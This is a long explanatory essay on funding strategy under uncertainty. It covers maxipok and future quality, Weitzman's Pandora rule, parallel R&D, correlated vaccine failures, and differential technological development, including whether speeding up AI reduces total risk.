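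Cotton-Barratt thought the stronger bias might be against unlikely scenarios, because people hate to look foolish. A person might reasonably give early AI a 1 per cent chance, but if it doesn't come early, people will probably think in hindsight that the chance was close to zero. Few people want to spend 20 years on work that will probably look like a waste. A donor can resist both biases more easily by settling the probabilities first and then judging every project against the same list of scenarios.

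That list also matters because a plan made for one scenario may do harm in another. In the opening example, work on the early case had no effect if the danger came late. If it instead did 0.25 units of harm, its expected value would fall from 1 to 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.8, the same as for work on the late case. If it did more than 1.25 units of harm, it would be worse than doing nothing.

Export controls on advanced chips may be a real example of short-term work that does harm later. They slow China's AI companies at first, but Ord thinks they may well have backfired by 2035 if they give China a reason to build its own chip industry and 13 years to get good at it. Loud warnings carry a similar risk. If campaigners persuade the public that AI will transform the world by a certain year and nothing happens, people may stop listening before the danger arrives. The claim that short-term work remains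 useful later is probably true of technical research and training people, but much less reliable for laws and public campaigns.

### Maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome

The formula for V treats every outcome as simply good or bad, so a donor who relies on it will see no benefit in making a good outcome better. Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the emulation roadmap, proposed a rule of thumb called "maxipok" that has the same feature. Under this rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

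Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an example in which following the maxipok rule leads to the worse choice. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from engineered diseases this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also make society permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, reducing the value of the future by 5 per cent. If surviving without this government is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. Maxipok still favours the government because it counts the 0.01 gain from safety but not the 0.05 loss of quality.

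The main defence of the rule is that likely futures fall into two groups, one extremely good and the other nearly worthless, with little in between. If so, almost the only way to improve the future is to make the first group more likely. Bostrom wrote that existential risk would be a less useful concept if likely futures varied continuously in value. He suggested that many reasonably good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time.

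Forethought doubts that they would. For example, a dictator with permanent control might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might deliberately avoid learning it.

Another way to defend the two groups is to suppose that value has an upper limit, which most surviving civilisations would nearly reach. The limit would have to be low enough for them to approach, but far above the value of the present world. Forethought adds that suffering seems to have no such limit, so very bad futures could still differ enormously from one another.

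The best use of resources may be so much better than the others that any future without it is nearly worthless by comparison. Forethought is agnostic about this, but replies that groups with different values might divide the available resources, and that the group with the best values might end up with any share from none to all. This seems to be its best argument, because the value of the future could then fall anywhere between nearly worthless and the best possible, even if one use of resources were far better than the rest.

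Another defence of maxipok is that only existential catastrophes have lasting effects. Forethought replies that advanced AI could enforce a set of institutions indefinitely, and that whoever first settles a distant star system might be able to hold it permanently. It considers a permanent arrangement of this kind at least as likely this century as extinction. This is a judgement about unprecedented events, and someone who thinks such arrangements are very unlikely has a good reason to stay close to maxipok.

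### From the size of a problem to the value of work on it

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) illustrates how much maxipok might leave out. He supposes that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding existential catastrophe this century, and that if it does, the future will be worth on average 10 per cent of the best attainable one. The expected value of the future is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 per cent of the best attainable value.

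| Change | Calculation | Gain, as a share of the best attainable value |
|---|---|---|
| Survival rises from 80% to 100% | 0.2 × 0.1 | 2% |
| Quality rises from 10% to 100% | 0.8 × 0.9 | 72% |
| Quality rises from 10% to 12.5% | 0.8 × 0.025 | 2% |

Completely fixing poor quality would gain 36 times as much as eliminating the risk of not surviving. Raising quality by only two and a half points would gain as much as guaranteeing survival.

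But no funder can completely solve either problem, and the ratio of 36 depends on how good the best attainable future is. If that future were twice as good as MacAskill supposed, the same surviving futures would be worth 5 per cent of it instead of 10. The ratio would rise from 36 to 76, although no project would do any more good than before.

The marginal value of work depends on how much an extra dollar raises survival or quality. By the product rule, one more percentage point of survival adds 0.1 points to the expected value of the future, and one more point of quality adds 0.8. Work on survival therefore does more good if the same money buys more than eight times as many points. Equivalently, it must raise survival by a larger proportion than the rival work raises quality. This proportional test does not depend on the best attainable future.

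MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell estimate that poor quality is about 100 times as large a problem as the risk of not surviving, and 10 to 100 times as neglected. They also think it is 10 to 100 times less tractable, which roughly cancels out the difference in neglect. Multiplied together, these guesses would favour work on quality by a factor of 10 to 1,000. MacAskill claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable in value, and says that tractability is the strongest argument against his view.

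The best case for putting survival first starts with what a single foundation can do, such as stockpiling protective equipment or paying for research on controlling AI. Rights for digital minds and rules for settling space need laws, and often treaties, which may run against the interests of people alive today. Work on them may also come too late, since AI safety took many years to become a field. Obligations to people alive today are another reason to prevent catastrophes first. The reply to *Broad Timelines* that favours early arrival also expresses doubt that a large share of work should go to improving futures in which humanity survives, although its writer is very uncertain about this.

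MacAskill and Trammell answer that AI safety looked just as hopeless a decade ago. They were sceptical themselves, and say that years of research and new organisations proved them wrong. This is encouraging, but it is a single success chosen in hindsight, so it doesn't show how often neglected fields succeed.

Preventing a catastrophe may be worth less than it seems, because the worlds that most need saving may have poor prospects anyway. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, the risk of catastrophe is 2 per cent, and a future without one would achieve 19 per cent of the best attainable value. If it is badly run, those figures are 38 per cent and 1 per cent. The average risk is 20 per cent and the average value is 10 per cent, so multiplying the averages suggests that eliminating the risk would gain 2 per cent of the best attainable value. The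 actual gain is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.38 × 0.01 = 0.0038, or about 0.4 per cent. Higher risk could also go with better prospects. If computers can do far more with a given amount of processing than people expect, AI may be more dangerous and the future it threatens more valuable.

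## When should a less promising project be funded first?

A funder who pays for projects one at a time can sometimes do better by starting with one that doesn't have the highest expected value. Weitzman (1979) proved this in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*. In his model, each project has a known cost and an uncertain payoff, and the funder learns the payoff only by paying the cost. The projects are rival ways of doing the same job, so only the best result is useful. Weitzman described the projects as closed boxes and the funder as Pandora, and economists still call this Pandora's problem.

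### Weitzman's rule

Each project has a reservation value, z, which satisfies

cost = expected excess of the payoff over z

A payoff below z counts as an excess of zero. If a funder already has a result worth exactly z, paying for the project would break even on average, so the project is worth trying only if the best result so far is worth less than z. Weitzman proved that the best plan is to try projects in descending order of z and stop once the best result so far exceeds the z of every remaining project.

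In his example, a research department wants a cheaper way to make a product and has two candidate technologies, alpha and omega. The figures here leave out interest.

| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 15 | 20 |
| Payoff | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise nothing |
| Expected payoff minus cost | 62.5 | 28 |
| Reservation value | 70 | 140 |

Alpha's reservation value is 70 because 0.5 × (100 − 70) = 15, and omega's is 140 because 0.2 × (240 − 140) = 20. The department therefore develops omega first, although alpha is cheaper, has a much higher expected payoff and never fails completely. If omega pays 240, the department stops; otherwise it develops alpha. The plan's expected value is −20 + 0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × 62.5 = 78.

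Starting with alpha is worth only 75. Both of alpha's possible payoffs are below 140, so the department would always go on to pay for omega too. Starting with omega is worth 3 more because it gives the department a 0.2 chance of saving the 15 that alpha costs.

Alpha is still the more valuable project. The department would lose 50 without alpha and only 15.5 without omega, and if it could afford just one project, it should choose alpha. The gain from funding the projects in the right order is also small. In Weitzman's own version, which has an interest rate of 10 per cent a period and a longer development time for omega, the better order is worth 56.3 and the other 55.9.

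Alpha's lower payoff of 55 doesn't affect its place in the order. Its reservation value would still be 70 if that payoff were zero, because the reason to try a project early is the chance of a result good enough to end the search. For a project that costs c and pays R with probability p and otherwise nothing, the reservation value is z = R − c/p. If two such projects have the same expected net gain, the less likely one goes first because its prize is bigger. But if every project would win the same prize, the one with the highest probability of success per dollar goes first, so Weitzman's argument gives no reason to favor a long shot with an ordinary prize.

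### Where the rule breaks down

Weitzman assumes that the funder knows the probabilities. If omega's chance of success were 0.1 instead of 0.2, its reservation value would be 40 and alpha would go first. The order switches at a chance of about 0.12, and few people can reliably tell a 10 per cent chance from a 20 per cent one for a technology that nobody has built. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) studies search by someone who doesn't know how the rewards are distributed.

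The funder in the model can also discard a bad result at no cost. If a failed attempt at omega did lasting damage worth more than 17.5, alpha should go first, because the expected damage adds to omega's cost. Weitzman notes that his formula can allow for an accident that ends the search and wipes out all rewards. A 5 per cent chance of such an accident would cut omega's reservation value from 140 to about 107, and a 14 per cent chance would put it below alpha's. The rule doesn't account for technologies that do harm because they succeed. It also doesn't fit the rivalry between routes A and B, because nobody can finish both and keep the better one.

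A less promising project can also be the better one to start with when its result shows whether another project is worth trying. Suppose omega depends on a chemical process that alpha would test, so that omega has a 0.4 chance of success if alpha pays 100 and no chance if alpha pays 55. Omega's overall chance is still 0.2, and neither reservation value changes, but starting with alpha is now worth 80.5 and starting with omega only 73.5.

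Weitzman thought it plausible that projects with informative results should move up the order, but he saw no simple rule for how far. Adam (1999) found in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* that reservation values remain optimal under a large class of learning rules. The method in *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023) recalculates these values after each result. In the example with the shared chemical process, recalculating would come too late to change which project is funded first, because omega would still rank first before any result was in.

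The order doesn't matter if the results add up instead of replacing one another. Alpha and omega are then worth 62.5 + 28 = 90.5 together, whichever is funded first. The rule can also fail if the funder can try only some of the projects or has a deadline. *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (2026) offers a method for projects with known deadlines, but guarantees only half the value of the best possible plan.

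Long shots also often benefit when a funder can abandon research halfway. *The Gittins Index* (2025), a tutorial on a wider family of rules that includes Weitzman's, lists projects with several stages among the features the original problem leaves out. Suppose the first 5 of omega's cost of 20 paid for a pilot study that would expose half of all failures. The department would then avoid spending the remaining 15 four times in ten, so omega's expected cost would fall to 14 and its reservation value would rise from 140 to 170.

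### Several projects at once

Testing projects one after another saves money but takes time. If the department developed alpha and omega together, it would pay 35 for an expected best result of 110, a net value of 75. That is only 3 less than the net value of the best sequence, so a modest benefit from finishing sooner would justify running both at once. *Batched Pandora's Box* (2026) studies plans in between, where the funder starts projects in groups.

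Richard Nelson was an economist at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he concluded that the case for parallel development was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, did not know which design would work best, and could build prototypes for little money compared with the cost of the whole system.

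He illustrated the argument in 1961 with an imaginary fighter aircraft, and *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) goes back over the numbers. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. With probability 0.4 the design is good, and finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise finishing it takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force finishes only one aircraft, and chooses a good design if it has one. The last column of the table adds $1 million for each month of development.

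| Plan | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost including delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

A second prototype costs $10 million but saves $12 million on average, because it cuts the chance of ending up with a poor design from 0.6 to 0.36. It is therefore worth funding even if delay costs nothing. When each month of delay costs $1 million, developing three prototypes at once is the best of Nelson's plans.

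Scherer objected that Nelson had compared parallel plans only with a single prototype, leaving out the option of building another after a poor result. That option, shown in the bottom row, is the cheapest in the table but also the slowest. It beats the parallel plans if a month of delay costs less than about $0.5 million, so the argument for parallel research depends on the cost of delay.

Scherer also considered experiments that each cost $1,000, take a year and have a 1 per cent chance of success. A success brings in $25,000 a year until year 25. A funder who had to run all the experiments in the first year should run 108. One who could spread them over two years should plan for 174 and cancel the second half if any experiment in the first half succeeds. This raises the chance of eventual success from 66 to 83 per cent and earns substantially more, while the average wait rises from 1 year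 to 1.42. Spreading the work over a third or fourth year adds little.

The atomic bomb programme shows why a funder in a hurry might back several approaches instead of choosing one. American officials at first backed five ways of producing the material for the bomb, and in May 1942 each was expected to cost about $100 million. The ranking of the five by apparent promise changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Separation by centrifuge was one of the favourites in December 1941, but it proved intractable, and officials cancelled its production plant in November 1942.

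### Failures with a common cause

Parallel projects give less protection if the same problem can make several of them fail. Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, included this risk in a model of Covid-19 vaccines. They used it to estimate how much manufacturing capacity governments should buy before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Waiting for the trial results would avoid buying capacity for vaccines that failed, but it would delay vaccination by at least three months.

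In the model, a vaccine succeeds only if four conditions hold: vaccination against the virus is possible at all, the platform (the general technology behind the vaccine) works, the narrower subcategory within that platform works, and the candidate itself has no fatal problem. Vaccines on the same platform share the first two conditions, and those in the same subcategory share the first three.

In August 2020 the team estimated a 0.9 chance of clearing the first hurdle and a 0.8 chance of clearing the subcategory hurdle. The chance of clearing the platform hurdle was 0.8 for established technologies such as viral vectors, which use a harmless virus to carry genetic instructions; 0.6 for RNA vaccines, which had never been approved for human use before the pandemic; and 0.4 for DNA vaccines. A candidate in phase 3, the last stage of trials, had a 0.5 chance of clearing its own hurdle, and one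 not yet in human trials had a 0.14 chance. A viral-vector vaccine in phase 3 therefore had a 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 28.8 per cent chance of success, and an RNA vaccine at the same stage had a 21.6 per cent chance.

A buyer with no other vaccines should prefer the viral vector. Once the buyer has other candidates, a new one raises the chance of at least one success by the probability that it works and all the others fail. The table uses the model's probabilities for phase 3 candidates and assumes all the viral vectors belong to one subcategory.

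| Viral-vector vaccines already funded | Gain from another viral vector | Gain from an RNA vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 points | 21.6 points |
| One | 14.4 points | 14.7 points |
| Two | 7.2 points | 11.2 points |

Once two vaccines have been funded, the weaker candidate adds over 50% more than the stronger one. If both funded vaccines have failed, a likely reason is that their platform or subcategory doesn't work, in which case a third vaccine of the same kind would also fail. The RNA vaccine could still succeed.

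A vaccine can add as much without using a different platform. A viral-vector vaccine from another subcategory would add 11.5 points, slightly more than the RNA vaccine. Using a different platform also doesn't guarantee a large gain. A DNA vaccine that had not reached human trials would share only the first hurdle with the rest, but it would add just 2.1 points because it would so rarely work.

The full model considers more than the chance of at least one success, because vaccination goes faster when more factories are making vaccines that work. Ahuja and colleagues found that, at a price of $10 for the capacity to make one course of vaccine a year, the best American portfolio had 27 candidates and could produce 462 million courses a month. They expected only 98 million of those courses to be of vaccines that worked. For the whole world, the best investment cost $37 a person and had expected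 benefits of $137 a person. Half the budget would still have brought $109 a person, because returns diminish as the portfolio grows.

The researchers also ran the model with stronger links between vaccines in the same subcategory, and the average country's portfolio grew from about 9 candidates to 14. That run is poor evidence about the effect of correlation, because it also changed the vaccines' chances of success. The researchers doubled the chance of failure at the subcategory level and halved it for individual candidates, which was meant to leave each vaccine's overall chance the same. But by their own figures, the chance of avoiding failure at both levels would triple for a vaccine that had not reached human trials, from 0.11 to 0.34, which is itself a reason to buy more candidates.

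Governments bought less than the team recommended on the basis of its model. Alex Tabarrok, a member of the team, recalls in Marginal Revolution's *Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021) that officials everywhere balked at the price of $100 billion or more for rich countries. The American programme still supported a range of vaccines. *COVID-19 Vaccine in Pregnant and Lactating Women*, a medical review, lists six leading candidates with federal support, two on each of three platforms.

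Several of the vaccines worked, including both RNA vaccines on that list, so variety turned out not to be critical. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge this and say they may have been too pessimistic about each vaccine or may have underestimated how closely the outcomes were linked. They estimate that following the model would have let the United States finish vaccinating by March 2021 instead of July, with extra benefits of $167 billion. But that gain comes from more capacity for the vaccines that succeeded, so it is stronger evidence for buying early and in large quantities than for buying many different kinds.

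### Whose portfolio should be diverse?

An investor spreads money across projects because one bad loss could be ruinous. A donor who wants a vaccine to exist has less reason to do this, since patients benefit equally whoever paid for it. The donor wants to raise the chance that somebody's project succeeds, and a small funder can often raise it most by putting all its money into whatever others have left unfunded.

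Suppose other funders already support three viral-vector vaccines from one subcategory, and a small foundation can pay for two more candidates in phase 3. Funding one viral-vector vaccine and one RNA vaccine would balance the foundation's own portfolio and add 12.2 percentage points to the chance of at least one success. Funding two RNA vaccines from the same subcategory would add 14.3 percentage points. The second choice makes the combined portfolio more diverse, although it looks reckless if the foundation considers only its own grants, because both could fail for the same reason.

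By the same reasoning, a funder with money for one project should choose alpha if nobody else will pay for either, but omega if somebody else is certain to develop alpha. In the second case, another grant for alpha adds nothing, while developing omega alongside it adds 12.5.

A funder has more reason to diversify its own projects if it benefits only from those projects. Countries buying vaccines were partly in this position, because they could not count on getting doses that others had ordered. In the vaccine model, access to many candidates matters more to rich countries than having a single global buyer. Together they gain $651 billion if they run their own programme and can buy from every manufacturer, but $573 billion if export bans limit them to five candidates. A worldwide programme that shared out doses in proportion to contributions would give them $648 billion, almost as much as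 their own unrestricted programme.

A funder that provides much of a field's money also has to diversify, because its portfolio makes up most of the field's combined portfolio. In 2017, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which supports vaccines against epidemic diseases, set out to spend about $140 million on vaccine platforms that could be used quickly against a new disease. According to *Prioritizing investments in rapid response vaccine technologies for emerging infections*, the coalition expected a diverse range of platforms to help because nobody knew which pathogen would come next.

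To fill a gap, a funder needs to know what others are doing, and small funders may all notice the same gap. If two foundations each pay for an RNA vaccine without telling the other, the second grant adds less than its donors expect. Publishing plans early would reduce this problem. A gap may also exist because better-informed funders rejected the project, as they might reasonably have done with the early DNA vaccine.

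Scherer points out that an organisation running several projects may favour the same broad approach in all of them, which makes them more likely to fail together. A small independent funder with different advisers may back something a large funder would never have considered, though this helps only if its judgement is reasonably good.

Gaps can also open suddenly when a large funder withdraws. According to *Balancing Innovation and Equity*, a review of preparations for pandemic influenza, an American agency called the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority was until recently the main funder of research on RNA vaccines against viruses. The review warns that lasting cuts to this funding will leave the world less ready for a pandemic. A small foundation that had sensibly left RNA vaccines to the government would then have good reason to reconsider, even if the vaccines themselves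 had not changed.

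## Does speeding up a beneficial technology improve the outcome?

Speeding up a vaccine by a year saves lives during that year. The benefit is less clear for a technology like emulation, whose main attraction is that the world might be safer if it came before designed AI. A donor who brings emulation forward by a year may not change which comes first, and the same money may also speed up something else.

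### From bans to timing

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) introduced the idea of differential technological development, which means trying to make protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones. Bostrom argued that if a technology is feasible and could make a lot of money, somebody will probably develop it even if it is banned. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal if the technology were a tiny machine that copies itself in the wild. He thought people had more control over how fast each technology advances, and perhaps over the order in which technologies arrive, than over whether they are developed. In biotechnology, for example, he favored promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and protective gear, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

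Bostrom also wanted superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to come early. He thought people would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that it could help with other dangers, such as those of nanotechnology (building machines atom by atom). Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. If each carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a superintelligence that turns out well removes the risk from nanotechnology, the total risk is 10 per cent with superintelligence first and 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19 per cent with nanotechnology first. But Bostrom thought nanotechnology might be worth having first if it was important to reach superintelligence through brain emulation, because nanotechnology would make emulation much easier.

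This calculation assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If rushing it doubled its risk to 20 per cent, developing it first would be the slightly worse order. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) suspects that few people would now see work on superintelligence as a way to reduce risk. He wonders how much such judgements depend on whichever danger people are discussing at the time.

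*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned Bostrom's idea into a principle for research funders and regulators. It cites the long effort to advance low-emission energy as a precedent, and the examples in this table all concern climate change.

| Class of technology | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Does gradual harm or could cause a catastrophe | Coal-fired power |
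| Safety | Modifies the risky technology to make it less harmful | Carbon capture at the power station |
| Defensive | Reduces the risk without modifying the risky technology | Flood barriers |
| Substitute | Gives similar benefits with less risk | Solar power |

The approach is feasible only if people can foresee or recognise what a technology will do, and can change its timing relative to other technologies. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible, and that acting may still help after a harmful technology has spread widely. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the peer-reviewed version, keeps both conditions but drops the old name.

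Sandberg writes in *Differential Technology Development* that a danger is easier to foresee when it follows from a defining feature of the technology. Before anyone had built a nuclear bomb, people could tell it would be far more destructive than a conventional one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Dangers are also easier to foresee when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly.

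Sandberg expects money to speed up research most in neglected fields that already have a working technical core. Solar panels are his main peaceful example. Their price has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings would cut it by almost 90 per cent. The Manhattan Project and the Moon landings also show that money can speed up a technology, but he considers them bad examples because each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

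### What a head start can change

Speeding up a beneficial technology can change which technology comes first, shorten the time people are exposed to some other risk, or bring benefits sooner. If it does none of these, it doesn't change the outcome.

In the example of routes A and B, speeding up B helps only if it makes B arrive before A instead of after it. Suppose B is equally likely to arrive at any time from 5 years before A to 45 years after it. B then has a 5 in 50 chance of coming first, the same 0.1 as before. Bringing B forward by a year raises this to 6 in 50, which adds 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006 to the chance of a good outcome. If B were certain to arrive at least 20 years after A, speeding it up by a year would add nothing.

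The original grant raised B's chance of coming first by 0.01 and lowered A's by the same amount, for a gain of 0.003. Suppose the research also makes a third technology possible, with conditional odds of 0.3, and moves 0.02 of probability from A to it.

| Route | Chance of coming first, before and after | Conditional odds | Change in the chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.5 | −0.015 |
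| B | 0.10 → 0.11 | 0.8 | +0.008 |
| Third route | 0 → 0.02 | 0.3 | +0.006 |
| Total | 1.00 → 1.00 | | −0.001 |

The grant does what the donor wanted for B, but it also shifts 0.02 of probability from A to the third route. That lowers the chance of a good outcome by 0.02 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.004, turning the gain of 0.003 into a net loss of 0.001. The donor breaks even if the third route takes 0.015 from A. If the third route's conditional chance of a good outcome were 0.6, the shift would instead raise the grant's gain to 0.005, so a spillover (progress on one technology caused by work aimed at another) isn't always bad. Shulman feared a harmful spillover from brain scanning, and Nielsen is among those who argue that even some AI safety research has plausibly brought superintelligence closer.

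### Less time exposed to other risks

Even if AI were certain to come first, speeding it up might reduce the total risk, because AI could then deal with other dangers sooner. Beckstead (2015), in *Differential Technological Development*, tested this argument with a simple model while working for the funder now called Coefficient Giving.

Beckstead used a survey of people at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19 per cent, of which 5 percentage points came from AI. He spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, and assumed that safely developed AI would make the other risks negligible from then on. Getting AI a year sooner would therefore remove 14/85, or about 0.16 percentage points, of other risk. AI's own risk would have to rise from 5 per cent to about 5.16 per cent, a relative increase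 of 3.3 per cent, to cancel this benefit.

More generally, if r is the ratio of AI risk to all other risks, a speed-up of n years breaks even when AI risk rises by n/(85r) of its value. The table gives Beckstead's rounded results for several ratios, including the survey's 5 to 14.

| AI risk ÷ all other risks | 1 year sooner | 5 years sooner | 10 years sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12% | 59% | 118% |
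| 0.3 | 3.9% | 20% | 39% |
| 0.36 (the survey) | 3.3% | 16% | 33% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 5.9% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.39% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 0.12% | 0.59% | 1.2% |

Beckstead left out how much speeding up AI by a year would raise AI risk, because he could think of no simple and reasonable way to model it. As an illustration, he supposed that it would take 20 more years of safety research to halve AI risk from 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent. Each lost year of research would then add 0.125 percentage points of risk, less than the 0.16 points that speeding up AI by a year would remove elsewhere, so the world would become slightly safer. But if 15 years of research were enough to halve the risk, the gain and the loss would be about equal. They would also be about equal with 20 years of research if the ratio in the left-hand column were about 0.47 instead of 0.36. Beckstead concluded that the net effect was unclear.

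Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, commented on the essay's original posting, GiveWell's *Differential technological development*. He estimated the ratio at close to 10, which in the model still weighs against speeding up AI. According to the bottom row of the table, a year's speed-up does harm if it raises AI risk by more than 0.12 per cent of its value, and in Beckstead's illustration each lost year raises it by 2.5 per cent. Tomasik added that people who care much more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness should oppose faster AI even if it made extinction less likely. An advanced AI would probably settle space and might cause suffering there, while other kinds of extinction would leave nothing from Earth to settle it.

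Beckstead listed many faults in the model himself. The most serious may be that it spreads the other risks evenly over time, which ignores the order in which technologies arrive. If AI were due in 2050 and atomically precise manufacturing in 2060, speeding up AI would not reduce the risk from the manufacturing, since AI would already be there to deal with it. If the manufacturing were due in 2050 and AI in 2051, speeding up AI by two years might avoid that risk altogether. AI might also leave some dangers in place, such as nuclear weapons. The survey's 5 per cent presumably already assumed some arrival date and some amount of preparation. The model also ignores every outcome except extinction, and it doesn't consider which country or company would get AI first.

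He had little confidence in the survey's figures, which came from people who were probably unusually worried about such risks. The figures are now useful only as a record of what one group thought in 2008. Anyone with newer estimates can still use his formula, but they will also need to know how much a year of preparation reduces the risk.

### Benefits that come sooner

Faster progress also lets people enjoy its benefits for longer. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, weighs these benefits against the dangers of science as a whole. He assumes that science will eventually enable small groups to make viruses far deadlier than natural ones, and that from then on, during what he calls the time of perils, everybody will face an extra probability, d, of dying each year. One more year of science makes people richer and healthier, but it also brings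 the time of perils forward by a year.

Clancy introduces the model with a parent whose child will be born just as the perils begin. Starting them a year earlier costs the child a fraction d of its expected lifetime welfare. It costs the grandchild the same, because a child who dies has no children. The benefits of science arrive slowly, so only the grandchild gets them. If x is the proportional gain in lifetime welfare from higher income and y is the gain from longer life, the parent is indifferent when

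2d = x + y

Clancy assumes that a year of science raises incomes by 0.25 per cent in every later year. In his measure of welfare, which rises with the logarithm of income, a healthy year is worth 2 units, so x is about 0.0025/2, or 0.125 per cent. Life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by 0.338 years each year. He credits science with 56 per cent of that rise, which makes y about 0.26 per cent. The break-even value of d is therefore about 0.2 per cent a year.

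The full model adds population growth, longer time horizons and discounting, and in Clancy's preferred version the break-even value of d falls to 0.12 per cent. He estimates that d will be between 0.002 and 0.04 per cent, using forecasts from a tournament in which 170 people debated existential risks. Half were superforecasters, people with a good record in short-term forecasting contests, and half were experts in relevant subjects. Even the top of his range is a third of the break-even value, so faster science looks clearly worthwhile if nobody expects it to end civilisation. Clancy estimates that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to somebody who earns $50,000 a year.

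The result can reverse once extinction enters the model. The experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times the risk implied by the superforecasters' forecasts. On the experts' figures, faster science is harmful in one version of the model if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. On the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth vastly more for that to be true. Only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity, so the disagreement rests on few people. The threshold is also unstable. In an earlier version, which Clancy summarised in *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks*, it was 400 years instead of 100, and the return on science was 220 times the benchmark instead of 70.

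Critics of that summary objected to Clancy's discounting. He gives later years less weight because each year brings some chance of an event, such as a transformation by AI, that makes past trends useless as a guide. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, an endless future at today's level of welfare counts as about 100 years of it, and at 0.1 per cent as about 1,000. One critic pointed out that people 10,000 years ago who discounted in this way would have traded our whole civilisation for a slightly better meal. Others replied that those people could not have known how their choices would affect us. That reply is reasonable for most policies but much weaker for extinction, one of the few events whose effects on the distant future are easy to predict.

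Clancy thinks faster science is very unlikely to do net harm. One of his reasons is that dangerous techniques may arrive whatever happens to scientific institutions, perhaps because AI companies make them possible. In that case, an extra year of science would bring benefits sooner without bringing the danger sooner. He also thinks better science might lead to countermeasures faster.

If faster science brought forward both the start and the end of the perils, people would not live through any extra dangerous years. The tournament's forecasts slightly support the idea that the perils will end. The experts' answers imply that the annual risk of an engineered pandemic killing more than 1 per cent of humanity will be 0.35 per cent between 2030 and 2050, and 0.05 per cent after that. Clancy warns that this drop is small compared with the spread of opinion.

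Leopold Aschenbrenner used a growth model in 2020 to argue that faster growth might reduce the total risk of catastrophe, because richer societies spend more on safety. For example, a 0.2 per cent annual risk adds up to 9.5 per cent over 50 years. If faster growth raised the annual risk to 0.3 per cent but made society rich enough to end the danger after 30 years, the total would be 8.6 per cent. A donor who relied on this argument would need good reason to expect the extra wealth to be spent on safety in time.

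### Can anybody steer technology?

Differential technological development requires people to tell protective technologies from dangerous ones, and Nielsen doubts that they often can. Many analysts thought Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, which seemed defensive, would make an American first strike more likely because it would weaken any retaliation. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who gives it only to his own side. Nielsen has heard well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces obviously defensive and others call them obviously offensive.

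Experts have also missed uses that later proved very important. In the 1960s, the Soviet scientist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to stop him from publishing, and American engineers later used his book in designing a stealth bomber.

Sandberg replies that foresight is useful even when it is unreliable. For example, it is fairly obvious that solar power is good on balance and that a new poison that lasts for decades in the environment is bad. Nielsen accepts that the effects of current technologies, such as fire-resistant building materials, are often reasonably clear. He recommends that independent people assess newer technologies repeatedly. A funder can therefore trust such judgements more for a product that is nearly ready than for a technology decades away.

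Knowing which technology should come first helps little if nobody can control the order. The mathematician John von Neumann argued in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He thought attempts to keep military science secret gained perhaps five years. Cutting off money may not stop research either. In 1996, the United States barred federal funding for research that harms human embryos, but private funders and individual states still paid for work on embryonic stem cells.

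Competition makes restraint harder, because a country or company that holds back may let a less careful rival go first. Honest mistakes can have the same effect. Suppose 20 laboratories could each release a dangerous technology, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Sandberg reviewed past bans and found that none was completely effective. The more successful ones mostly covered technologies that few people wanted, such as human cloning, or that needed large and visible facilities, such as nuclear weapons.

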